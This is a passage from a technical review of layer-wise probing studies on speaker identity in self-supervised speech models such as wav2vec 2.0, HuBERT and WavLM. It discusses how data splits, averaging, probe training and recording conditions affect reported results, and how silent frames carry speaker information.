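where *s* depends on the speaker and stays constant, and *p*ₜ depends on the sound and changes. The average over *T* frames is *s* plus the average of the *p*ₜ. If the sounds vary independently with variance σ², the variance of that second part is only σ²/*T*. Neighbouring frames often belong to the same sound, so the reduction is smaller in practice. Still, with ten sounds a second, a five-second utterance contains about 50, enough to cut the phonetic variance to something like a fiftieth.

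Averaging over an utterance should therefore help a speaker probe most in layers where the sounds account for much of the variation. In Shen and colleagues' results, phone accuracy is close to its highest in layers 5 to 8, the same layers where speaker accuracy dips. Averaging might raise speaker accuracy in those layers and move its peak to a later layer, which would explain why Chiu and colleagues found the peak at layer 9.

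Gubian and colleagues also averaged frames, but only those of a single speech sound. That leaves most of the phonetic variation in place, and they found a dip like the one Shen and colleagues found with single frames.

This explanation fits wav2vec 2.0 better than the other models. Chiu and colleagues used the same averaging for all eleven models, yet HuBERT-Base peaked at layer 4 and WavLM-Base at layer 0. The peak at layer 9 is also uncertain, because they chose it on only 200 test utterances.

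Averaging cannot explain why Mohamed and colleagues disagree with Shen and colleagues, since both probed single frames. The number of speakers cannot explain it either. Shen and colleagues' classifier had to choose among about 250 people, while Mohamed and colleagues' chose among 40. The harder task should have lowered Shen and colleagues' scores, but theirs were higher.

### Frames from one utterance on both sides of the split

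A speaker probe needs training and test data from the same people but different utterances. If frames of one utterance appear in both sets, the probe can do well by recognising something particular to that utterance, such as background noise. Self-attention makes this easier because it can spread such details to every frame's vector.

Mohamed and colleagues put no utterance in both the training and test sets. Neither did Chiu and colleagues, who had only one vector per utterance. Shen and colleagues say that they split their data at random, in the same proportion for each speaker, but not whether they split it by utterance or by frame. If they split it by frame, nearly every test frame came from an utterance that also had frames in the training set. Suppose each frame had a 20% chance of being in the test set. For a test frame from an utterance with five sampled frames, the chance that the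 other four were also in the test set is about 0.2⁴, or one in 625. With 15 sampled frames, the chance that the other 14 were is about one in six billion.

The random sampling that Gubian and colleagues describe would have had a similar effect. Dev-clean has a little over five hours of speech from 40 speakers. Drawing 25,000 training segments from it gives more than one per second of speech, so almost every test segment would come from the same utterance as several training segments.

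This overlap could help explain why Shen and colleagues found high speaker accuracy in the last layer, Gubian and colleagues sometimes did, and Mohamed and colleagues, who had no overlap, found low accuracy. But overlap could raise accuracy in layer 12 so far above layer 11 only if the vectors of layer 12 contained much more information specific to each utterance.

Sadok and Alameda-Pineda altered recordings by adding noise, shifting the pitch or masking short stretches, then measured how well the vectors of the altered versions matched those of the originals. In wav2vec 2.0, the match became much worse over the final two layers for every kind of alteration. Those layers are therefore sensitive to acoustic details, including some that have nothing to do with the speaker.

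Overlap may have inflated Shen and colleagues' 94.5%, but it is unlikely to account for all of it. They used about 230,000 frames, with at most 15 per utterance, so there were at least 15,000 utterances. Their probe was too simple to memorise that many one by one, because a linear classifier with 768 weights per speaker cannot fit arbitrary labels for them all. They also ran the same procedure on their speech-recognition checkpoint, and its speaker accuracy fell in the late layers.

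Splitting by utterance does not remove the problem entirely. Recordings from the same reading session, which share a microphone and a room, can still fall on both sides of the split.

Shen and colleagues also used different recordings from Mohamed and Gubian. They used train-clean-100, which is part of the 960 hours on which wav2vec 2.0 was pretrained, while Mohamed and Gubian used dev-clean, which is not. Pretraining on the recordings could make their speakers easier to identify. But Sadok and Alameda-Pineda also used train-clean-100 and found no rise, so pretraining on the recordings is not enough to produce one.

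### Probe training and feature scale

The ridge classifier of Shen and colleagues has a property that matters here. It minimises

‖*Y* − *XW*‖² + α‖*W*‖²,

where *X* contains the frame vectors, *Y* the speaker labels, *W* the weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If a layer's numbers are a hundred times smaller, weights a hundred times larger give the same predictions, and an α ten thousand times smaller gives the same total penalty. Shen and colleagues searched for the best α between 0.001 and 100,000, which largely cancels any difference in scale. The method also has an exact solution, so its result does not depend on when training stops.

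By contrast, Gubian and colleagues trained for five passes over the data, and Chiu and colleagues for one. A classifier trained this briefly can miss a weak speaker signal that a ridge classifier would find, especially where a layer's vectors are small or differ only slightly. Gubian and colleagues chose a training set large enough that more data no longer improved training accuracy, but they do not report whether more passes would have helped.

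Their measurements suggest this is a real risk. In every layer, the average length of the vectors was close to the length of the average vector, so the vectors all share a large component. A probe has to ignore that component and use the small differences around it. Subtracting the mean and rescaling each dimension would make this much easier.

Faint speaker information in layer 12 could therefore explain why Shen and colleagues report high accuracy while others report lower accuracy in the late layers. Logistic regression can be sensitive to scale too, and Mohamed and colleagues do not say how strongly they penalised large weights or whether they rescaled the vectors.

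### The anomaly at layer 11

Several studies using different probes found unusual results at layer 11. Shen and colleagues found that speaker accuracy drops by 13.5 points from layer 10 to layer 11, and phone accuracy by 22.2. Gubian and colleagues saw severe drops at layer 11 in both the English and French models, regardless of the test language.

Gubian and colleagues tested whether the lengths of the vectors could explain the drop. In the French model, the lengths became much more uniform at layer 11, while their average stayed about the same. The Mandarin model showed a weaker version of this change. The English model showed no clear change, so vector length does not explain the drop there. Gubian and colleagues leave the anomaly unexplained but suspect that it comes from the architecture, partly because layers 11 and 12 of wav2vec 2.0 also stand out in Mohamed and colleagues' results.

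Sadok and Alameda-Pineda found something similar without a probe. For each utterance, they measured how evenly the frame vectors spread across the available directions. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the shares of the total squared length that lie along each principal direction, their measure is

*E* = −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ.

The measure is high when the directions have even shares and low when a few dominate. In most models it declined only slightly with depth, but in wav2vec 2.0 Base it fell sharply at layer 11, almost to the level of a spectrogram. The measure does not subtract the average vector first, so a larger component common to all frames would also lower it. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda mention rounding training targets to codes as a possible cause but do not rule out others.

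In *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021) measured how closely each layer's vectors correlate with the output of the convolutional encoder. In the pretrained model, the correlation fell through the middle layers and then rose again, but at least one of the last two layers often broke this trend. The break disappeared when they masked part of the input, as in pretraining, and looked only at the masked frames. In these frames, the last two layers also carried more information about phones and words than they did in unmasked speech.

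One possible reason is the training loss, which compares the top layer's output with the target only at masked frames. Nothing directly constrains that output at unmasked frames, so speaker information could remain there or disappear without affecting the loss. Probing studies normally use unmasked speech, so they test the top layer where training constrained it least. Pasad and colleagues say only that the irregularity is connected to the training objective and that the exact relationship is unclear.

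They did not find the irregularity in models fine-tuned for speech recognition. If layers 11 and 12 stand out in Mohamed and colleagues' results for the same reason, that is further evidence that their model was pretrained but not fine-tuned. But fine-tuning changes the top layers most, so those layers could stand out in a fine-tuned model for a different reason.

### Does the pretraining language matter?

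Gubian and colleagues tested four models, each pretrained on a different language (English, French, Mandarin or Vietnamese), on all four languages and on Thai. Each model did better on phones and lexical tones (the pitch patterns that distinguish words in some languages) in its own pretraining language, and this advantage emerged around layers 4 to 6. The researchers found no such advantage for speakers. A model pretrained on Mandarin was no better at separating Mandarin speakers than one pretrained on another language.

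Speaker accuracy on the Mandarin recordings was lower for all the models, probably because of a labelling error. The corpus has 60 speakers according to its file names, but 40 according to the paper that describes it. If two labels refer to one person, the probe can't reliably separate them, which lowers its accuracy.

The English and French models both peak early, so the early peak is not specific to English. In the last layers, the French model fell below the untrained network and the English one did not. Language may not be the cause of this difference, because the models also differ in the amount and source of their pretraining audio. Results for layers 11 and 12 may vary even among models that share an architecture and have not been fine-tuned.

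### An experiment that would settle it

One experiment could separate these explanations by comparing wav2vec2-base, wav2vec2-base-960h and an untrained network with the same architecture on dev-clean, which was not used to train either checkpoint. For each of the thirteen layers, the researcher would subtract the mean, rescale each dimension, and train the same linear probe until it stopped improving. Doing this for single frames split by utterance, single frames split at random, and utterance averages would take 117 small probes in total.

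If, with single frames split by utterance, speaker accuracy at layer 12 stays high in wav2vec2-base but falls below the untrained network's in wav2vec2-base-960h, the checkpoint is the likely reason for Mohamed and colleagues' result. If wav2vec2-base scores well at layer 12 only when the frames are split at random, overlap between training and test utterances produced most of the 94.5%. If its best layer moves to about 9 with utterance averages, averaging explains the peak that Chiu and colleagues found. If layer 12 of wav2vec2-base does well in all three conditions, the lower scores for late layers in other studies of that checkpoint probably came from the scale of the vectors or from stopping the training too early. Repeating the single-frame test without rescaling and with only five passes of training would check this.

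## What a speaker probe recognises: voice traits and recording conditions

A speaker probe learns to predict a label attached to a set of recordings, so it can use anything those recordings have in common, even when the training and test data share no utterances. That includes the speaker's vocal tract length, habitual pitch and accent, but also the microphone, the room and any background hum. Probes for single traits show which properties of a voice are available to a speaker probe. To find out how much the recording conditions contribute, researchers have to vary them while keeping the voice the same.

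### Sex, pitch, tempo and energy

Chiu and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on five traits as well as on speaker identity, again with TextrolSpeech. The table gives the range of the best validation accuracies across their eleven pretrained models. The last column gives the range for the five networks trained specifically to recognise speakers, which turn each utterance into a single vector called a speaker embedding.

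| Trait | Classes | Best layers | Speech models | Speaker embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 3 to 7, but 19 in wav2vec 2.0 Large | 98.8–99.4% | 99.4–99.7% |
| Pitch | 3 | 0 to 3 | 92.2–94.1% | 83.7–86.3% |
| Tempo | 3 | 8 to 11 of 12, 15 to 24 of 24, 48 of 48 | 84.8–87.7% | 67.5–68.7% |
| Energy | 3 | 0 to 5, but 12 in HuBERT-XLarge and 19 in wav2vec 2.0 Large | 67.1–73.4% | 64.6–67.4% |
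| Emotion | 8 | 7 to 11 of 12, 9 to 15 in larger models | 91.7–95.7% | 89.7–94.4% |

These figures come from a revised version of the paper, in which Chiu and colleagues chose each layer by its validation accuracy instead of its test accuracy. In the revision, the best layer for speaker identity in wav2vec 2.0 Base moves from 9 to 3, which agrees with the early peak that other researchers found. Layer 9 had beaten layer 3 by only five utterances on the test set, so its lead was probably noise. In wav2vec 2.0 Large, the best layer moves from 5 (94.9%) to 19 (96.0%). So in that model, at least, speaker identity is slightly easier to read from a late layer than from an early one.

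Pitch is easiest to recover from layers near the input, and tempo from layers much nearer the top. The probe receives only an average of the frame vectors over the utterance, so it cannot measure tempo by counting speech sounds. The individual frame vectors must already reflect the speaking rate, or something that goes with it, such as the share of time spent in pauses.

The labels for pitch, tempo and energy come from *TextrolSpeech* (Ji, Zuo and colleagues, 2023), which measured all three with software and classed each as high, normal or low according to its distribution over the whole corpus. The paper does not report how many recordings fall into each class, so the baseline for these probes is unknown. Because the same cut-offs apply to everyone, most of the voices labelled high-pitched are probably women's, and a probe that detected only the speaker's sex would get many of the pitch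 labels right. One way to avoid this is to measure pitch relative to each speaker, as in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (2026).

Energy depends on the recording as much as on the voice. A loud file may come from someone speaking loudly, a nearby microphone or a high recording level. wav2vec 2.0 also rescales each recording before the first layer, which removes differences in overall loudness. A probe then has to infer energy from other cues, such as vocal effort or background noise, which may partly explain why energy has the lowest scores in the table.

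Even combined, these coarse labels could not reliably identify a speaker. Sex and three levels each of pitch, tempo and energy divide people into at most 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 54 groups. A probe that had only these labels could do no better than name one person per group. With 1,327 speakers who all spoke equally often, it would be right at most 54 times in 1,327, or 4% of the time. The speaker probe on WavLM-Large reaches 98.7% accuracy, so it must rely on much finer differences.

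The comparison with speaker embeddings suggests that training on speaker labels discards some information about tempo. Even the weakest speech model beats the best embedding by 6 points on pitch and 16 on tempo. Chiu and colleagues could pick the best of at least 13 layers for each speech model but had only one vector from each speaker network. This favours the speech models, though probably not by 16 points. A more likely reason for the tempo gap is that a network trained to recognise speakers gains little from keeping properties that change between one person's utterances, such as speaking rate.

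### Emotion and the "neutral" label

Probes recognise emotion almost as accurately as sex, and Chiu and colleagues report that accuracy for emotion changes little from the first layers to the last. However, most of the recordings have the same emotion label. TextrolSpeech combines five collections of emotional speech with two much larger ones, LibriTTS and VCTK, in which Ji and colleagues labelled every recording neutral. The emotional collections make up 16% of the corpus according to Chiu and colleagues, or 18% by Ji and colleagues' count (42,909 of 236,220 recordings). A probe that always answered "neutral" would therefore be right at least 82% to 84% of the time.

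This limits how much accuracy can vary across layers. A curve that stays between 84% and 96% looks flat on a scale from 0 to 100, even if the probe's ability to tell anger from fear changes a lot from layer to layer.

Recognising the collection would also help. A probe that could tell the studio recordings of actors from the audiobooks would know when to stop answering "neutral". But that would not be enough to explain the scores. Take 84% as the share of recordings from LibriTTS and VCTK, and suppose the probe got every one of them right. To reach a total accuracy *A*, it would still need an accuracy of

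(*A* − 0.84) / 0.16

on the emotional collections. That is 48% for the lowest-scoring model and 73% for the highest. If the probe made any mistakes on the neutral recordings, it must have done better than this on the emotional ones. Guessing among eight emotions would give about 12.5%, so the probes do seem to recognise something about how the actors spoke.

It is less clear whether the probes would recognise emotion in speakers they were not trained on. Chiu and colleagues split the data by utterance, so the same actors appear in the training and validation sets, which they list as a limitation. Testing on a collection left out of training would be more informative, especially with balanced accuracy, where always answering "neutral" would score only 12.5%. The results for speaker embeddings raise the same doubt. One of these embeddings, CAM++, scores 94.4% on emotion, higher than all six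 of the smaller speech models, although nothing in its training encouraged it to preserve emotion.

### Which traits account for the most variance

A probe can detect a trait that accounts for only a tiny part of the variation in the vectors. In *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features*, Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper instead asked what the largest differences between utterances correspond to. They averaged WavLM-Large's layer 6 vectors over each utterance in LibriSpeech's 100-hour training subset and applied principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which the averages vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variance, and so on. They kept 50 directions.

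Each utterance then has one number per direction, called a component. For every pairing of a component with a measured trait, the researchers calculated

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²,

where *y* is the measured value, *ŷ* the value predicted from the component, and *ȳ* the mean. A score of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means that the component predicts no better than the mean. For sex they used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce.

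Component 1 was the best match for average pitch, sex, jitter (small irregularities in the timing of vocal-fold vibration) and the ratio of harmonic to noisy sound. Component 2 matched intensity and speaking rate, component 4 matched the second formant, and component 11 matched two measures of high-frequency content and noisiness. The third and first formants appeared only at components 24 and 26, respectively.

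The result for component 1 is the most secure, because pitch and sex are among the largest differences between voices and they match the direction of greatest variance. The evidence for the later components is weaker. Janse van Rensburg and colleagues measured the relationships on 100 hand-picked utterances from only ten speakers. If a trait hardly varied within a speaker, those utterances would amount to little more than ten data points. A line fitted to ten points would typically reach an *R*² of about 0.55 by chance for the best of 50 unrelated components. The researchers found similar patterns at layers 5 and 7, but with the same ten speakers. Their experiments with resynthesised speech provide better support, since editing a component changed pitch, intensity and some other traits in the expected way.

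Several of the measured traits depend on the recording as well as the voice. Janse van Rensburg and colleagues note that the recording channel also affects the ratio of harmonic to noisy sound and the rate at which the waveform crosses zero. Intensity depends on the distance to the microphone. If component 2, the second-largest difference between LibriSpeech utterances, follows intensity, some of it may come from differences in recording set-up.

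### Static and dynamic traits

Rhythm, pauses and intonation also differ between people, but systems trained to recognise speakers seem to make little use of them. In *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues tested seven speaker embeddings, three of which use WavLM as their first stage. They trained linear regressors to predict measured traits from each embedding, and kept each speaker in a single cross-validation fold so that a regressor could not succeed by memorising individual speakers.

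The embeddings predicted average pitch and measures of voice quality well, but were poor at predicting speaking rate, the length of voiced and unvoiced stretches, and variation in pitch and loudness. A non-linear regressor gave similar results, so the poor predictions of these dynamic traits were not simply due to using a linear one. Chiu and colleagues also reported low scores for tempo with a different set of embeddings.

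The neglected traits would help to identify people. Carbonneau and colleagues compared how long speakers hold each type of sound, using a distance between distributions of durations. For vowels, consonants and pauses, two people with nearly the same speaking rate were at least about five times as far apart as two random halves of one person's recordings. Many of the speakers had different native languages, which probably increased the contrast.

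These embeddings come from networks trained on speaker recognition, so they do not directly show what a probe on HuBERT or WavLM relies on. Tempo can also be decoded from the speech models. But a speaker probe is trained to separate speakers, as those networks are, and static traits are present in almost every frame. A probe that identifies speakers well from static traits gains little from learning about rhythm.

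### Accent, age and other groups

A speaker's sex, age and dialect don't change, at least within a corpus, so it is easy to mistake speaker recognition for trait recognition. If the same people appear in the training and test data, a probe can recognise a person and output the label it learned for them. Herron and colleagues saw something close to this. Their first linear probes did far better on training speakers than on new ones, because the probes had learned to assign particular people to groups.

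To keep the probe from relying on speaker identity, Herron and colleagues tested it on new speakers and changed its design. The changed probe compresses the vector linearly to five numbers, then predicts the group from them. A second classifier tries to identify the speaker from the same five numbers, and training adjusts the compression so that this classifier fails. Any remaining group information should then apply to people in general. One of the two datasets has no speaker labels, so they could only approximate the separation between training and test speakers. They treated every combination of recorded attributes as one person, which gave 146 "speakers" for a group of 593.

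With these precautions, sex was still easy to detect, but no other characteristic could be detected with near-perfect accuracy. Age, dialect and native-speaker status were detectable to some degree in most models. Ethnicity was barely detectable in some models and undetectable in others, and socio-economic background was not consistently detectable in any. Apart from sex, little of this information was detectable in the earliest layers. The amount detectable increased until about layer 10 of 24 in the large models, and in most pretrained models it then stayed fairly level.

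A probe identified over 1,000 known speakers almost perfectly from the same voice commands. High speaker accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model represents speakers' social or regional groups. A probe can learn how one person sounds in a set of recordings without learning anything that applies to another person with the same accent.

The high scores for sex do carry over to new speakers. In *What do End-to-End Speech Models Learn about Speaker, Language and Channel Information?*, Chowdhury, Durrani and Ali (2023) used different speakers for training and testing, and linear probes on four other networks still reached 96.8% to 99.2% accuracy. Always choosing the more common sex would have given 56.7%.

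### When a speaker comes with one microphone

A volunteer who reads an audiobook for LibriSpeech usually records in one room with one microphone, so all of that person's recordings may share an echo, a hum and a frequency balance that no other speaker's recordings have. A probe could do well by learning these instead of the voice, even when the researcher splits the data by utterance. Lepage and Dehak (2026) point out in *Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition* that noise, room acoustics, microphone and compression all stay the same within an utterance, just as the voice does.

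Speech models keep information about recording conditions. Chowdhury and colleagues trained probes to distinguish satellite recordings, high-quality broadcast video and telephone calls. They tested two convolutional networks, one trained to recognise speakers and the other Arabic dialects, and two sizes of Mockingjay, an early self-supervised model that learns to rebuild hidden parts of a spectrogram. With the vectors of all layers combined, accuracy ranged from 85.5% to 96.6%, highest for the larger Mockingjay, against 32% for always choosing the most common class. Probes could also identify the recording type from each individual layer of all four networks.

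To check that the probes had not simply memorised the answers, the researchers gave the utterances random labels, and accuracy fell by 64 to 84 percentage points. However, the telephone calls came from one corpus, and the satellite and broadcast recordings from the training and evaluation parts of another. Anything that differed between these sources, including the speakers and the topics, could have helped the probe, and the random-label check does not rule this out. Chowdhury and colleagues report a similar pattern without the telephone calls, so the poor quality of telephone sound is not the whole explanation.

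Their result, that recording conditions are easy to read from the networks, shows that the networks do not ignore those conditions. It is compatible with their interpretation that the networks cope well with varied recordings, but equally with a speaker probe that depends on the recording conditions.

Background sound can also be read from wav2vec. *What Do Speech Foundation Models Not Learn About Speech?* (2024) reports two scores per layer for recognising environmental sounds. Between layers 0 and 4, one rises from 48 to 74 and the other from 68 to 86. Speaker identity is also often easiest to read from these early layers.

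Noise can change which layers are most useful for identifying speakers. *Spatial HuBERT* (2023) compares the layer weights learned for its model when speakers are identified from clean and noisy recordings. Layer 5 received most of the weight with clean recordings, but layers 6 and 7 received almost all of it with noisy ones. Layer weights are an imperfect guide to where information is, but the shift suggests that a peak found on clean audiobooks may be at a different layer for other recordings.

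### The same voice under different conditions

Carbonneau and colleagues directly tested whether their seven speaker embeddings reflect only identity by keeping the speaker fixed and changing only the recording. They divided one person's recordings into two groups, altered one group, and measured the equal error rate of a system trying to tell the groups apart by the similarity of their embeddings. If the embeddings reflected only identity, the system could do no better than chance, and the error rate would be 50%. An error rate near zero means that the embeddings differ between the two groups as they would between two speakers.

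| Comparison | Three embeddings built on WavLM | Four other embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Different people | 0–5% | 0–3% |
| Same person, two random halves | 50–51% | 50% |
| Same person, short and long utterances | 32–39% | 30–35% |
| Same person, white noise 20 dB below the speech | 33–38% | 15–34% |
| Same person, white noise as loud as the speech | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Same person, low frequencies boosted | 32–44% | 1–41% |

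Moderate noise moved the embeddings noticeably, and heavy noise moved them nearly as far as a change of speaker. The boost to low frequencies does not change who a human listener thinks is speaking, but it caused almost every altered recording to be classed as a different speaker's when one of the embeddings was used. Correcting the frequency balance returned the error rate to between 45% and 50%. The length of the file also affected the result. Networks trained to distinguish people in varied conditions are therefore still sensitive to recording conditions, and training a probe on one set-up per speaker does less to make it ignore them.

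In *Probing the Information Encoded in X-vectors*, Raj, Snyder and colleagues (2019) trained a probe to identify the recording session from x-vectors, an earlier kind of speaker embedding. The recordings covered 62 people in more than 800 sessions. The probe identified the correct session about 45% of the time, whereas recognising the speaker and then guessing one of that person's sessions would succeed only about 7% of the time. When the probe was wrong, it usually chose another session by the same speaker.

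However, Raj and colleagues made four versions of each utterance, one clean and three with added music, speech or noise, and put a random 90% of all versions in the training set. Nearly every test item therefore had another version of the same utterance in the training data. The probe may have identified the session by matching these versions, so 45% probably overstates how well x-vectors identify a session.

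A training experiment in *SSPS* (Lepage and Dehak, 2025) gives a clearer idea of how much a shared recording can matter. Lepage and Dehak studied networks that learn speaker embeddings without labels, by making the vectors for two excerpts of the same utterance similar. Such excerpts share a microphone and a room as well as a voice. When the researchers instead paired excerpts from different recordings of the same person, the error rate on VoxCeleb fell from 6.30% to 1.72% for one method, SimCLR, and from 3.07% to 2.36% for another, DINO. They attribute the improvement to the network no longer learning the recording conditions. Some of it may come from training on more varied speech, since people also speak differently from one video to the next.

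Training a speaker probe rewards it for giving the same answer for all utterances labelled with the same speaker. If those utterances were recorded in the same room, the room is as good a cue as the voice. The pretraining of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT does not reward matching excerpts in this way.

### A split that separates voice from recording

The simplest remedy is to split the data by session. Each speaker needs recordings from at least two sessions, with different equipment and in different rooms, so that a researcher can train the probe on one session and test it on another. VoxCeleb's identification test is close to this, because it holds out a whole video of each celebrity. Using the same number of training utterances, the researcher could compare each layer's accuracy on new utterances from the training session with its accuracy on the other session. The difference would show how much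 that layer's score depends on the session.

That difference is an upper estimate of the effect of the recording, because voices also change from day to day. Isolating the effect of the equipment requires recordings with the same voice and words, which the VOiCES corpus provides. Its creators played LibriSpeech recordings aloud in several rooms and recorded them again with 12 microphones in various positions, as *A study of the robustness of raw waveform based speaker embeddings* (2021) describes.

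With such recordings, a researcher can test whether a probe relies on the voice or the room by changing each speaker's room between training and testing. Suppose the probe trains on 40 speakers in four rooms, with ten speakers per room and each speaker recorded in only one room, as in LibriSpeech. It is then tested on new utterances from each speaker in a different room. If the probe relies on the voice, it will still identify the right person, but if it relies on the room, it will tend to pick one of the ten people recorded in the test room during training. If its errors were unrelated to the room, about 26% of them (10 of the 39 wrong names) would fall on those ten people. A much higher share would show that the probe was relying on the room, and repeating the test at each layer would show where this happens most.

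Replaying an audiobook in a new room adds the effects of that room and a new microphone, but it does not remove the hum of the room where the volunteer recorded it. Because that hum is still correlated with the speaker, a probe could use it to identify them. Ruling this out requires recordings of the same people on different days and with different devices, with each device used to record many of the speakers.

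## Where in an utterance and along which directions speaker identity lies

A layer produces one vector for each frame, and each vector contains hundreds of numbers. A probe's accuracy doesn't show which frames, or which combinations of numbers, let it identify the speaker. The main evidence about frames is a 2022 experiment in which the speaker was especially easy to identify from silent ones. To study the combinations, several researchers have compared the directions in which vectors differ between speakers with those in which they differ between sounds.

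### Silent frames in HuBERT

Feng, Hsu and Lee (2022), in *Silence is Sweeter Than Speech*, ran HuBERT-Base on VoxCeleb and divided each layer's frame vectors into ten equal fragments. According to Nagrani and colleagues, a VoxCeleb clip lasts 8.2 seconds on average, so a typical fragment has about 41 frames. Feng and colleagues averaged the vectors within each fragment and gave a speaker classifier the weighted sum

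*f* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*₁₀*f*₁₀,

where training set the ten weights together with the classifier. Because a large weight may only make up for small vectors, they measured each fragment's importance by *w*ᵢ‖*f*ᵢ‖, the weight times the vector's length. By this measure the last fragment was the most important in all twelve layers. It also contained more silence than the others.

To find out whether the last piece mattered because of its position or its content, Feng and colleagues cut each test recording into ten pieces, reordered them and reran the classifier without retraining it. The piece that had been last was now in the middle but still came out as the most important. They conclude that content matters, but this control is weak. Training had fixed one weight for each place in the sequence, and the paper does not make clear whether the weights moved with the pieces. If they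 did, the old last piece automatically kept its large weight. If they stayed in place, the result shows only that this piece produces long vectors, which may or may not help identify the speaker. Retraining the classifier on shuffled recordings would have been a better test.

They also found that accuracy was roughly 30% to 50% lower for recordings with less than about 5% silence. Background noise could explain this. VoxCeleb includes clips from red carpets and outdoor stadiums, and a clip with constant noise rarely drops below a loudness threshold. It would therefore count as having little silence, and the noise itself would make its speaker hard to identify.

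The stronger evidence comes from silence that the researchers added to each recording, making it a tenth longer. They divided the lengthened recording into eleven fragments and trained a classifier on one fragment at a time, using a learned mixture of HuBERT's layers. Random guessing among the 1,251 speakers would be right 0.08% of the time.

| Fragment used | Silence added at the front | Silence added at the end | No silence added |
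|---|---|---|---|
| Added silence | 49.9% | 53.6% | – |
| First tenth of the recording | 33.7% | 38.2% | 41.8% |
| Second to ninth tenths | 36.4–41.0% | 36.4–43.3% | 41.8–44.0% |
| Last tenth | 41.6% | 35.4% | 42.3% |

The added silence identified speakers at least 8 points better than any fragment of the original recording. The last column, however, does not fit the earlier finding about natural pauses. The last tenth had the most silence and the highest importance, but on its own it identified speakers no better than the other tenths. The importance measure seems to be as unreliable as SUPERB's layer weights, and the evidence that silence holds speaker identity depends on the added silence.

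When the classifier used the whole recording, adding silence at the front equal to a tenth of the recording's length also raised accuracy slightly, from 80.7% to 82.4% for HuBERT-Base, from 73.9% to 74.8% for wav2vec 2.0, and from 89.0% to 89.2% for HuBERT-Large. Adding a fifth lowered accuracy below the original level for all three models.

### How speaker information reaches a silent frame

A natural pause contains room noise and microphone hiss, which can differ between speakers' recordings, while digital silence, a run of zeros, contains neither. Feng and colleagues don't specify which kind of silence they inserted, but zeros are the simplest choice. If they used zeros, the added stretch was the same for every speaker, so any speaker information in its vectors must have come from other frames.

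*Fine-tuning wav2vec2 for speaker recognition* (Vaessen and van Leeuwen, 2021) describes the architecture that wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT share. Three parts of this architecture let one frame affect another. One is a normalisation step after the first convolution. For each of 512 filters, it subtracts the filter's average output and divides by the standard deviation, both calculated over the whole recording. Layer 0 is therefore not strictly limited to 25 milliseconds of sound.

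This step should have little effect on digital silence. The first convolution computes weighted sums of samples, so a run of zeros gives a constant output. Sound waves average close to zero, so that constant is very close to the filter's average output over the recording. Subtracting the average leaves almost nothing, whoever is speaking. An exception would be a recording with a constant electrical offset.

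The second route is a convolution just before the transformer, which mixes each frame with others up to about 1.3 seconds away on either side. The third is self-attention, which can draw on the whole recording in every layer. *Improving Streaming Transformer Based ASR Under a Framework of Self-supervised Learning* (2021) replaced both the normalisation and the wide convolution because neither suits a recogniser that has to work while someone is still talking.

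If the added silence was digital, a probe on those frames should do little better than chance at layer 0 and improve once the other two routes take effect. Feng and colleagues mixed all the layers in this test, so their results cannot confirm this prediction.

The added silence was usually close enough to speech for this to work. Meng, Goldwater and Tang (2025), in *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models*, removed the input outside a window around each frame and measured how much the frame's vector changed. In HuBERT, it hardly changed once the window extended 2 seconds on either side. The silence added to an average clip lasted only 0.8 seconds. A second measurement, based on derivatives, showed that the influence of other frames increased until layer 7 and then levelled off. Both measurements average over all frames, though, and silent frames may draw on more or less context than speech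 frames do.

Adding silence also made the speaker harder to identify from the speech fragments, especially those next to the silence. The first tenth lost 8.1 points when silence came before it, and the last tenth lost 6.9 points when silence came after it. Feng and colleagues infer that silence gathers speaker information from the other fragments. But self-attention copies information without removing it from its source, so gathering alone would not cause a loss. Perhaps the neighbouring frames attended partly to the silence and took in less from other speech, but that would not explain why the first three tenths also lost 2.5 to 5.4 points when the silence was at the end of the utterance.

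Some independent evidence suggests that transformers treat silence specially. *Towards Building ASR Systems for the Next Billion Users* (2021) examined a speech recogniser's attention heads, which determine which frames each frame draws on. Most heads attended either to neighbouring speech sounds or to the nearest silence. This fits the idea that silent frames hold information for other frames to use. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) mentions a similar proposal for image models, in which background patches hold information about the whole picture. But silence may simply be a harmless place to attend, since attention weights must add up to one and a head must therefore attend somewhere even when no other frame is useful to it.

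ECAPA2, a network trained specifically for speaker verification, handles silence differently, giving silent frames low weight when it combines frames into an embedding (*Speaker Embeddings With Weakly Supervised Voice Activity Detection For Efficient Speaker Diarization*, 2024). When Vaessen and van Leeuwen fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 to recognise speakers, it hardly mattered which frame they took from the last layer. With the better of their two classification losses, the equal error rate was 2.11% for the average of all frames, 2.15% for the first frame, 2.18% for the last and 2.40% for one chosen at random. The architecture can therefore make the speaker identifiable from almost any frame when it is trained to recognise speakers.

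### Voice, recording or less interference

Even if the information came from other frames, it could describe the recording rather than the voice. Self-attention can copy traces of a room's echo into a silent frame as easily as traces of a vocal tract. The choice of dataset makes it less likely that recording conditions explain the whole result. Feng and colleagues followed SUPERB's split of VoxCeleb. If that is the official identification split, which holds out one video per person, a classifier that had learned the sound of particular videos would have done badly. Some celebrities may still appear repeatedly on the same programme, so their videos could share recording conditions. A clearer test would train the probe on silent frames from one room and test it on silent frames from another, which the VOiCES recordings allow.

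Silent frames may also contain no more speaker information than speech frames but be easier to read, in which case it would be wrong to say that speaker information is "stored" in silence. In the simplified model from the comparison of averages and single frames, each vector is *s* + *p*ₜ, where *s* depends on the speaker and *p*ₜ on the sound. At ten sounds a second, a 0.8-second fragment of speech contains about eight sounds, and the average of *p*ₜ varies a good deal from fragment to fragment. Added silence is the same "sound" every time, so the classifier's input has less irrelevant variation.

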